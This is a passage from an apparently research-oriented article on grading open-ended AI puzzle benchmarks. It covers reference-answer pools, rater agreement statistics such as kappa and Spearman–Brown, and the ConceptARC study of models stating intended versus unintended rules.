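OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 74.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.1% and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at 62.9%. Kimi K3 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.0%. With only 255 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. If 5% of the puzzles (about 13) have a second valid answer, a model that gave that answer each time would lose five points.

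These scores cover nine of the leading models in late 2026. They do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which took the top two places in another benchmark from November 2026, *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Sharma and colleagues graded every answer with three model judges from two companies to find out how much the judge mattered. Any two judges agreed on 95–97% of verdicts, and switching judges changed a model's score by at most 1.6 points. They also graded the same answers against both the old and the new references. The table shows seven of the nine models.

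| Model | First spoiler block | Extracted reference | Change | Largest difference between judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.0% | 74.8% | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | −2.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 62.9% | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 60.7% | −2.2 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.6% | 51.1% | +0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.6% | 49.8% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
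| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5% | 28.3% | −1.2 | 1.2 |

For the two Opus models, changing the reference had at least three times as large an effect as changing the judge. For Kimi K3 the reference had a somewhat larger effect, and for the other four models the two effects were about the same size. The models ranked in the same order with both references, and changing the judge only swapped two models that were 0.6 points apart.

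Most of the scores fell because the old references were often incomplete. When a reference answered only one part of a multi-part puzzle, the judge sometimes accepted a partial answer. Sharma and colleagues think the effect would be larger in benchmarks where the judge sees only a short reference, because their judge also saw the full post, which let it recover from most of the bad references.

The close agreement between judges doesn't show whether the references are complete. All three compared each answer with the same accepted solution, so they could all reject "time" for the same reason.

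The accepted answers are also public. If a puzzle has two good answers, a model trained on the accepted one has an advantage over a model that works out the other. All nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on the 56 test puzzles posted since May 2026 than on those posted in 2020 or earlier. Sharma and colleagues don't treat these drops as a measure of memorisation, because the newer puzzles may be harder and three of the models have training data that runs into June 2026.

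### Building a pool

To build a pool of accepted answers, researchers first run a pilot in which people try to solve the puzzle, which quiz writers call play-testing. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, recommend that researchers also take their own tests and keep score, because people soon notice an unfair question when they lose a point on it.

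The pilot has to be large enough to find the less common answers. If a fraction p of solvers would give a particular answer, the probability that at least one of n solvers gives it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that they work independently. For an answer that 5% of people would give, 20 solvers have a 64% chance of finding it and 60 have a 95% chance. For an answer that 1% would give, it takes about 300 solvers to reach 95%.

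In *ProtoQA*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) collected 100 answers to each of 154 questions modelled on the American game show *Family Feud*. One asked people to name something they usually do before leaving the house for work. The answers cost five cents each, or about $5 per question, not counting the experts' time.

The next step is to group equivalent answers. For each question, two of Boratko and colleagues' experts grouped the answers separately, and a third person helped settle the final groups. All four experts had first worked through ten questions together to agree on how broad a group should be. With puzzles, the hard part is separating rewordings of the same rule from rival rules. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), a framework for evaluating answers to open questions, has one category for answers that mean the same as the reference and another for different answers that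 are equally valid.

Someone then has to score each group. ProtoQA gives an answer one point for each person in its group, so washing earned 43 points and breakfast 30. *VQA* (2015), a test with questions about pictures, gives full credit for any answer that at least three people gave and a third of the credit for an answer that only one gave.

An answer's popularity is a sensible measure of what people usually do before work, but it doesn't measure whether a rule fits. In a Bongard problem, half the solvers may propose a rule that fails on one picture while only one person notices a rule that separates the two sides perfectly. Raters should therefore check each group of answers against the written standard, preferably without knowing how many people gave that answer.

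Averaging over the pool causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues grade each answer to a mathematical modelling problem by comparing it with all the available prize-winning papers and averaging the results. One problem was about momentum in tennis. Ten of the eleven winning papers found evidence for it, and one did not. An answer that agreed with the majority scored 0.909, and an answer that agreed with the other paper scored 0.091, even though Wu and colleagues thought the disagreement came from a choice between valid statistical tests. They left such problems out of their main ranking.

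For pattern puzzles, using the best match makes more sense. A solver who states one acceptable rule has solved the puzzle and should not lose credit for omitting the other rules in the pool.

The pool should also record why the author or a rater accepted each answer. Quiz writers already do something similar. In a question quoted by Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, the answer is "potential energy", and the writer instructs the quizmaster to accept specific types such as gravitational potential energy, ask for more detail if a player says "energy", and reject "potential" on its own. For "cow" in Khovanova's list, the recorded reason would be that its letters are in alphabetical order and those of the other words are not. A later rater could then check that claim, and would know to accept the same reason in other words.

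### Finding answers the pilot missed

A pilot with people will miss rules that only a program or a language model produces, such as the shorter rule that Depeweg and colleagues' program found for Bongard's problem 27. Raters should therefore also review the answers from the actual test. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues did this for 301 factual questions in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). They collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems and judged each one by hand, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was already on the reference list. They then added the accepted answers to the list.

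If there are too many answers to review, the puzzles that nearly every model gets wrong are a good place to start. Those puzzles may just be hard, but the key may also be wrong or another answer may be defensible. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, had experts recheck the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. The experts found that 2 of the 40 should be removed and 19 revised. In Puzzling-Bench, the same approach would start with the 17 unsolved puzzles, including the one about pi.

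Solvers also need a way to challenge a decision. In major quiz competitions, organisers write a summary of the dispute, get both sides to agree on it, and send it to experts without the players' names. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest a similar process for language models. The organisers would reveal the questions and answers after everyone had submitted, let developers protest, and compute scores only after settling the disputes.

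When the list of reference solutions grows, the organisers have to grade every solver's answers again. Otherwise, a model tested in January could lose a point for an answer that earns credit in June. The organisers need to keep every solver's original answers and publish each score with the version of the list used to grade it.

### How longer lists change the scores

Most of the evidence comes from factual question answering, where researchers have long used exact matching. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added alternative names from a database to the reference answers, so that "Tim Cook" would count as well as "Timothy Donald Cook". This raised a model's accuracy by 0.7, 1.5 and 4.8 points on three sets of questions. They checked 50 newly accepted answers from each set by hand, and 47, 48 and 50 were correct.

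They also warn against accepting too many answers, since a list of every possible string would give every model a perfect score. Even a valid alias can be a wrong answer. When they added aliases to the training data, for instance, "Everton F.C." became an accepted answer to a question about Everton football club's nickname.

Adding the answers that people accepted made a much larger difference. When Kamalloo and colleagues did this for questions from one of the same collections, the accuracy of their 12 systems rose by an average of 24 points. The table shows five of those systems.

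| System | Original list | Expanded list | Rank before | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, with example questions | 33.9% | 75.8% | 11 | 1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 1 | 2 (tied) |
| InstructGPT, without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 12 | 4 (tied) |
| EviGen | 51.8% | 67.1% | 3 | 8 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 10 | 12 |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gained the most. Without examples it tended to write long statements, which rarely matched a short reference exactly. DPR copied its answers from passages of text and gained the least. Grading against the original list had therefore penalised long answers as well as wrong ones, and the ranking changed when people corrected for this.

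*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) also reports gains that varied by system. Counting answers that human raters called definitely correct raised the systems' accuracy by 18% to 32% in relative terms. Counting possibly correct answers too raised it by 42% to 71%.

The method used to expand a list of reference answers can also affect how systems rank. *Return of EM* (2024) compares automatic measures, including several that expand the answer list, on five systems and two sets of questions. Only two of the measures, both of which expand the list, ranked the systems in the same order as human judges on both sets.

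These figures probably overstate what a longer list would add to a modern puzzle benchmark. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, more than half of the correct answers that exact matching missed meant the same as an answer already on the list, and a good model judge can accept many of those. A judge told to compare answers with one reference is much less likely to accept a different rule that also fits, so answers based on different rules are the most important ones to include in a pool.

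## Having people rate the answers

Raters still have to judge any answer outside the pool of reference solutions, and they will sometimes disagree. Testers need a procedure that prevents avoidable disagreements and a rule for settling the rest.

### Preparing the raters

Written criteria are easier to apply with examples of passing and failing answers. In *Measuring Reasoning about Teaching for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines*, people had to spot the flaws in a lecture. The researchers had planted some of the flaws, but people could also earn credit for an unplanned one if the rater found it justifiable. "Spoke too fast" was specific enough to count, while "didn't know how to teach" was not. For puzzles, the examples should include some borderline answers and the reason for each decision, and they should come from puzzles that are not in the test.

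Raters also need an option for answers they can't understand. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) classified by hand the rules that solvers gave for grid puzzles, and marked a rule "unclear" if they could not confidently assess it.

A trial round shows where the criteria are vague while they are still easy to change. In *An Assessment of Human–AI Interaction Capability in the Generative AI Era*, six raters discussed the scoring guide and then independently scored the same ten people. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, was 0.756, where 1 is a perfect match. They then discussed the largest discrepancies and split into three pairs, which each scored 37 more people and reached correlations of 0.916, 0.851 and 0.765. The discussion may have helped, although one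 pair agreed only slightly more closely than the original six.

Raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. In *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022), Collins, Wong and colleagues shuffled ten human answers to each question with ten from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. People then scored each answer from 1 to 7 without knowing its source. Raters may still guess the source from the style, because models often write longer and tidier answers. Asking every solver for a single sentence makes the source harder to guess.

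Each rater should then work alone and see the answers in a different random order. Identical answers to a question need only one rating, which also guarantees that two models get the same score for the same words. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged models' answers to riddles from dozens of communities. Each rating applied to every model that gave the same answer to a riddle, so 68,067 ratings covered 100,769 responses. Despite thorough instructions, the ratings for 2.38% of responses were invalid, including all the ratings for one community, so each rater's first batch is worth checking before they do the rest.

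### Settling disagreements

Suppose raters A and B judge the same 100 answers. Both accept 40 and both reject 45. A alone accepts another 8, and B alone accepts another 7. The model's score is between 40% and 55%, depending on how the 15 split answers are counted.

The score is 40% if both raters must accept an answer, the rule Langenfeld and colleagues used for Bongard problems. With a majority vote, a third rater judges the 15 answers the first two disagreed on. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, a study of creative thinking, discarded ideas that at least two of three raters called nonsense. Two raters can also settle the answers they disagreed on by discussing them until they agree.

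These rules allow different mistakes. Suppose each rater wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones, and that raters make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater decides | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two raters must accept | 19% | 0.25% |
| Majority of three raters | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring both raters to accept an answer removes almost all the wrong acceptances but nearly doubles the wrong rejections. It therefore suits lenient scoring poorly, since raters are most likely to miss unusual but good answers. A majority vote among three raters reduces both kinds of mistake when the raters err independently, but they often make the same mistakes. If two of the three fail to notice that the letters of "cow" are in alphabetical order, the majority will reject a good answer.

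Discussion works well when one rater can show the other a fact, such as a picture that breaks the proposed rule. It works less well when the raters differ over what is reasonable, because the more confident person may simply win. A sensible compromise is for raters to discuss whether a rule fits the items, but vote on whether it is reasonable. Researchers should keep the first, independent ratings, because the verdicts raters agree on after discussion don't show how difficult the decisions were.

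### Measuring agreement

In the example, A and B agree on 85 of the 100 answers. Some of that agreement would happen even if they gave their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same acceptance rate but chose which answers to accept at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

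A accepts 48 answers in total and B accepts 47. By chance, both would accept 0.48 × 0.47 = 0.226 of the answers and both would reject 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.276, so pₑ is about 0.501. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.70.

Now suppose the puzzles are much harder. The raters still disagree on 15 answers, but they both accept only 2 and both reject 83. A accepts 10 in total and B accepts 9, so chance agreement rises to 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.828. Kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.13.

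| | Easier puzzles | Harder puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 40 | 2 |
| Both reject | 45 | 83 |
| Only A accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only B accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.501 | 0.828 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Score if both must accept | 40% | 2% |
| Score if either is enough | 55% | 17% |

When most answers are wrong, two raters can agree often just by rejecting nearly everything. On the harder puzzles, at least one rater accepted 17 of the 100 answers, but both accepted only 2. They agreed on 85% of the answers, yet the model's score could be 2% or 17%, depending on whether an answer must be accepted by both raters or only one.

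But a low kappa does not always mean the raters were careless. In *SpecEval* (2025), people judged whether 60 model replies followed the developers' published rules of behaviour. Kappa was low, which the researchers attributed to most replies complying. With so few exceptions, a handful of disagreements has a large effect on kappa. The best solution is to publish all four counts along with kappa, so readers can see how often the raters agreed on acceptances and on rejections.

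Raters can agree well on open answers. Nguyen and colleagues had a second native speaker rate 4,246 of the riddle answers, from 19 communities. Agreement on whether an answer was correct, measured by kappa, was 0.80 overall. It ranged from 0.59 for the Ukrainian riddles to 1.00 for the Luganda riddles, excluding two communities with too few correct answers.

The raters agreed much less about the type of answer, partly because the guidelines did not make clear when a correct answer needed the separate label "different valid answer". Kappa was only 0.31 across 13 categories, or 0.41 with partial credit for related categories. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use these categories only descriptively. Benchmark designers who want to count unintended but acceptable answers have to define that category more carefully than "correct".

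### What psychologists have learned from open answers

Psychologists have scored answers like these for decades. In the Similarities subtest of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the examiner names two things and asks what they have in common. *Perceived negative consequences of dyslexia* describes the scoring of a Dutch version, in which most items earn 0, 1 or 2 points. For a car and an airplane, "both need gasoline" earns one point and "both are means of transportation" earns two. Both answers are true, but the second earns more because it names a broader category.

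This kind of scoring can be very consistent. Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, reports that three graduate students independently scored 60 people on Similarities and three other subtests that need judgment. The intraclass correlations were between 0.91 and 0.97. Canivez adds that clinicians without the publisher's training might not do as well.

Even trained scorers make mistakes they don't notice. In *Assessment of a model for achieving competency in administration and scoring*, all 23 postgraduate students made at least one error in giving or scoring the Wechsler test. A faculty member found 176 errors, while the students found 21 of their own and their peers found 9. Most of the errors were minor, and the faculty member judged 21 of the 23 students competent.

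In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, in which experts rate the creativity of each work in a set. The experts work independently and rate each work relative to the others. They get no definition of creativity and no training, because the technique treats their consensus as the standard. When Amabile had three groups rate children's collages, reliability was 0.73 among psychologists and 0.88 among art teachers. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reviews how creativity researchers have used the technique.

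Having people rate the answers suits only part of puzzle grading. Whether a rule is true of all six pictures on the left is a factual question, so raters who disagree can check the pictures. Consensus is a better guide to whether a rule that fits the pictures is reasonable.

The review also shows how a large panel can make weak agreement look strong. In one study, 10 poets rating poems had a reliability of 0.83, and 106 college students had 0.94. With only 10 students, the figure dropped to 0.53. These are reliabilities of the panel's average rating, which improve as the panel grows. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the relationship:

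R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the average of k raters. Working backwards from the panels of 10, a single poet's reliability was about 0.33 and a single student's about 0.10.

The formula can also estimate how many raters a study needs. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) rearranges it for a target of 0.8:

n = 0.8(1 − r) / 0.2r

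By this formula, about 8 poets or 36 students would be enough. A reliable average isn't necessarily correct, though, since a large panel of students may consistently prefer poems that poets think are bad.

Averaging ratings has a similar benefit in divergent-thinking tests, which ask for many ideas, such as uses for a brick. In the study that discarded nonsense ideas by majority vote, reliability was 0.661 for a single rating and 0.854 for the average of three. *Use or Consequences* averaged only two raters, and the reliability was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the question.

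*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) compared two ways for raters recruited online to score people's ideas. Rating each idea separately and averaging the scores gave good reliability with enough raters and questions. Adequate reliability was hard to get with "snapshot" scoring, in which a rater gives one score to a person's whole set of ideas. Puzzle raters should therefore judge each answer separately rather than give a model an overall mark.

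Experts sometimes barely agree with each other. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated haiku, and the reliability of their average was below 0.20. The researchers discarded the ratings. Internal consistency, a different measure, was above 0.80, so a study that reported only that figure would have looked sound.

Raters can also put answers in the same order but use different parts of the scale. Cseh and Jeffries give the example of a judge whose scores are always two points higher than another's. These judges are perfectly consistent, which is enough for ranking the answers. But if every answer above a fixed score passes, they will pass different numbers of answers, so a study that reports pass rates needs a measure of absolute agreement.

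Another option is to use judges who already do this kind of work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends building benchmarks around existing practices for judging human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges used the same criteria, based on decades of experience, to mark solutions from models and human contestants.

This argument is strong where such a practice exists. For pattern puzzles, the closest examples are the Similarities subtest and the quiz competitions that Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe. Bongard problems have no official judges, so researchers still have to write and test their own criteria.

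### Errors and borderline answers

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes, and others show that an answer is borderline. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or misread instructions, and human label variation as disagreement that comes from real ambiguity or differences between people. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences among model responses, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

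Error probably causes a larger share of the disagreements about puzzles than of those about preferences, because most puzzles leave less room for taste. But variation among raters isn't limited to matters of taste. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that it is widespread in natural language inference, where raters decide whether one sentence follows from another.

Khovanova's list of cow, hen, pig and sheep shows the difference between an error and a disagreement. A rater who rejects "cow" because they didn't notice that its letters are in alphabetical order has made an error. Another rater may notice the order and still reject the answer because they think a spelling rule is unreasonable in a list of animals. More careful rating would prevent the first rejection but not the second.

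When two raters disagree, a bare "reject" doesn't show whether one of them made a mistake, so raters should write a short reason with each verdict. If a reason is false, the rater can correct the verdict. If both raters' reasons are true and they still disagree, the answer is borderline or the criteria are unclear. It is best to collect the reasons during rating. *In the Eye of the Beholder* contrasts an older dataset, in which people explained labels that others had chosen, with newer ones in which the same person gives the label and the explanation.

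Researchers can also have raters judge some of the same answers again a few weeks later. Raters will usually repeat a considered opinion but probably won't make the same slip twice.

Some raters are also consistently stricter than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats this as a stable tendency, separate from how ambiguous a particular item is. Kappa detects it poorly. In the example with the easier puzzles, A and B accepted almost the same number of answers. If A had instead accepted all 15 of the split answers, A would have accepted 55 and B only 40, but kappa would still be about 0.71. Comparing the raters' acceptance rates shows the difference directly. The raters can then discuss how strict to be, which is more useful than arguing over each of the 15 answers.

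### Reporting the share of raters who accept

A single verdict doesn't show that an answer is borderline, so researchers can instead report the share of raters who accept it. An answer that three out of five raters accept gets 0.6, and a model's score is the average over all its answers.

The average can also hide how much raters disagree. Suppose five raters judge 100 answers from each of two models. All five accept 60 of Model X's answers and reject the other 40, while exactly three of the five accept each of Model Y's answers. Both models have an average acceptance rate of 60%.

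| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of raters who accept | 60% | 60% |
| At least half must accept | 60% | 100% |
| All five must accept | 60% | 0% |

The models tie on the average, but each wins under one of the other rules. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the cutoff as a policy decision. Researchers should choose it before they see the results, and can also publish the scores at other cutoffs.

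Guerdan and colleagues also warn about forcing raters to choose. A rater who thinks that "accept" and "reject" are both reasonable has to pick one, perhaps arbitrarily. A 60–40 split could come from two firmly opposed groups or from ten people who were all unsure. Letting raters select every reasonable option, or adding a "maybe" that means both are reasonable, distinguishes these cases.

The share is only a rough estimate when few people rate each answer. With five raters, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and with 20 raters it is still about 11 points. Averaging over many answers makes the model's overall score more precise, but not the share for any one answer.

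Pandita, Welty and colleagues report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) that three to five raters per item is common. They used simulations to find how many ratings are needed to tell two models apart. One simulation drew on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They randomly altered 30% of one simulated model's responses and varied the total number of ratings. They needed 5,000 ratings to detect the difference when they reduced each item to its most common rating, but only 1,000 when they compared the full distributions of ratings.

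That result came from only 10 conversations, each rated by 100 people, and people disagree a lot about safety. A puzzle benchmark needs more items than that, and most of its answers will be clearly right or clearly wrong. It makes sense to have two people rate every answer and to send the ones they disagree on to a larger panel. The panel should also see a sample of the answers on which the first two agreed, because two raters can agree on an answer that many other people would dispute. If 70% of people would accept an answer, two raters will both accept it 49% of the time.

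The published data should identify the rater for each rating, even if only by a number. A strict rater tends to give lower ratings to every answer they judge, so their ratings are not independent of one another. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this dependence, the p-value for the 5,000-rating comparison fell from 0.045 to 0.019, making the evidence for a difference look stronger than it was.

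## Grading an answer that fits but is not the intended one

Some answers that reach the raters fit every item in the puzzle but state a different rule from the author's. A model that gives many such answers can score very differently under strict and lenient scoring.

Answers that fit an unintended rule can make up a large share of those a strict key marks wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found that 38.59% of 184 wrong answers people gave to letter-string puzzles followed an alternative rule. For example, "i j k e" fits the rule "Replace the last letter with 'e'". *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that a valid alternative rule could explain 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors, or 46%.

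### A procedure for disputed answers

A grader can handle such an answer in five steps:

1. Restate the answer as a test that gives a definite result for each item.
2. Apply the test to every item in the puzzle.
3. Compare the rule with the written standard.
4. Ask raters who have not seen the reference solution whether the rule is reasonable.
5. Record the result in a category of its own.

A puzzle adapted from the GPT-4 paper shows how to restate an answer as a rule and check it. It uses a scrambled alphabet in which b, f, z, t, n come in that order, and so do j, r, q, a, h. The solver sees "b t z f n" change to "b f z t n" and must change "h r q a j" in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives "j r q a h". Suppose a solver instead writes "h a q r j" and explains that the second and fourth letters change places. The grader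 then checks this rule against the example. Swapping those two letters does turn "b t z f n" into "b f z t n", so the rule fits the only example the solver saw.

Whoever restates the answer should not improve it, because adding a condition that the solver left out can make a bad rule fit. If the wording has two plausible readings, the grader can test both and mark the answer unclear if only one fits.

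The procedure works only if the solver states a rule. A grader who sees only "h a q r j" has to guess which rule produced it, and a determined person can find a rule that fits any answer, as the formula that continues 2, 4, 8 with 7004 showed. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes the same difficulty with grid puzzles, where a solver who applies the correct rule incompletely can produce the same grid as one who applies a narrower rule in full.

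Checking every item matters because rules that fit only some items are common. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines people's wrong answers to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

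LeGris and colleagues had a language model propose small edits to a program for each intended rule, and kept the edited programs that reproduced a person's wrong answer. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers. Among those, 20.9% came from rules that fit some of the demonstrations but not all, and only 1.7% from rules that fit every one. In one puzzle, the intended rule turns the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer turned the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third.

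The intended rule should go through the same test. Beger and colleagues found a misplaced cell in a demonstration for one of the grid puzzles in their study. Such an error could make a correct statement of the intended rule appear to fail.

A rule that passes on every item may still fail the written standard, which also excludes disguised lists and rules too vague to sort new items. *A2RBench* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle that turns [5, 6] into [10, 12]. One solver might say "double each element" and another "multiply the first element by 2, then the second by 2". The two rules agree on every list of two numbers, but only the first covers a list of three. The second rule is definite enough if every list in the puzzle has two numbers, but too narrow if their length can vary.

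The raters who judge whether the rule is reasonable should see the items, the restated rule and the standard, but not the author's answer, because knowing it may make any other rule look like a mistake. It also helps to mix in some intended rules and some that clearly fail, or the raters will soon realise that every rule they see is unintended. Someone else can compare the model's answer with the author's afterwards.

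Five categories are enough for the record: the answer states the intended rule, states another rule that meets the standard and that raters find reasonable, states a rule that fits but is not acceptable, fails on at least one item, or is unclear. Anyone can then calculate both the strict and the lenient score from the same data, which would not be possible if graders recorded only "right" or "wrong".

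### The ConceptARC study

Beger and colleagues sorted answers in much this way. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are like ARC's but simpler. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The solver states the rule and produces the output grid, so a grader can mark the two separately.

The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. The models received the puzzles either as images or as text, with each cell's colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which online participants solved the same puzzles as images.

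The researchers put each rule into one of three classes. A correct-intended rule captures the abstraction the puzzle's designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule works on the demonstrations but misses that abstraction. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration. One team member classified each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed uncertain or disputed cases.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude and one human participant gave this rule. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, was incorrect because it did not fit every demonstration. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encoded each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit every demonstration, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended, although it led Gemini to the wrong output grid.

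A simplified version shows why Gemini's rule can work on one grid and fail on the next. Suppose a grid has three shapes of equal size: blue (code 1) at the top, grey (code 5) in the middle and red (code 2) at the bottom. Sorting by code puts blue and red first, so Gemini's rule removes the top and bottom shapes, as the intended rule does. If the next grid has grey at the top, blue in the middle and red at the bottom, Gemini's rule still removes blue and red, but the intended rule removes grey and red. The order of the codes is arbitrary, and someone looking at the picture would not see the codes.

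An unintended rule can also lead to the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort them by code and return the second smallest. That happened to give the correct answer, so a grader who checked only the grid would not have noticed the unintended rule.

The correct-unintended class contains more answers than lenient scoring should accept. Some of its rules handle each demonstration as a separate case, and the written standard would reject these as disguised lists. Others are much harder to dismiss. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all of the puzzle's test grids.

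### Results with text and images

The next table shows the kinds of rules that came with correct output grids. The models read the puzzles as text, could run Python code, and had their reasoning length set to medium.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
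| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people (75.6% against 73%), so grading only the grids would have hidden this difference.

When given the puzzles as text, o3 got 117 grids wrong. For 61 of them, the rule it stated fit all the demonstrations but was not the intended one. Its grids nearly always matched its stated rules, so most of those 61 grids were probably correct under the rule it stated.

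The next table compares three ways of scoring the same answers. The two columns for rules combine the study's figures for correct and wrong grids and count unclassified rules as failures.

| Model and input | Correct grid | Intended rule | Any rule that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 72.1% |
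| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 17.3% |

On text inputs, o3 scores far higher than Claude on grids but about the same on intended rules. Gemini scores higher than Claude on grids but lower on both measures of rules. Part of Gemini's lead on grids comes from formatting. Claude's score rises from 55.0% to 59.2% if the grader accepts correct grids in the wrong format, while Gemini's stays the same.

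With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Grading only the grid therefore understates how often the models find the intended rule from images, but overstates it for text, at least for o3 and Gemini.

Unintended rules seem much rarer in the study by LeGris and colleagues, who also analysed wrong grids from two newer models. Rules that fit every demonstration explained 3.0% to 6.7% of the errors their method could reproduce, compared with about half of o3's wrong grids in ConceptARC. The models and most of the puzzles were different, but the method probably explains much of the gap. LeGris and colleagues looked for rules a few edits away from the intended one, and their edits could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so their search would miss many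 of the elaborate rules that o3 wrote out. Reading the solver's explanation is a better way to find unintended rules, if the explanation is accurate.

### Limits of the ConceptARC study

The comparison with people has an obvious weakness because people saw pictures, while the models in the main comparison read digits. People could not have sorted shapes by colour code because they never saw the codes. They might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested this. The results do support their narrower claim that a high score on the text version does not show that a model used humanlike abstractions.

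The data on people is also incomplete. The earlier experiment collected no rules for wrong grids. For correct grids, about 19% of the rules were missing or too unclear for the researchers to classify. If the unclassified rules had the same mix as the others, the share of unintended and incorrect rules would be about 9% instead of 7%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be about 26%, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini. That extreme is unlikely, but the true figure for people could be well above 7%.

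Classifying the rules took judgement, so four annotators independently classified 192 of them, taken equally from the three models and from people. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Disagreements on this scale could shift each percentage by a few points, but they could explain a gap of 20 points between models and people only if the annotators were consistently harsher on models. That is possible, because annotators could tell that a rule about "non-zero numbers" came from a model.

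A model's rule for a puzzle also varied between attempts. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and only about 55% of the grids led to the same class of rule every time. The overall percentages stayed stable, so the results describe a model's general tendency better than its approach to any particular puzzle.

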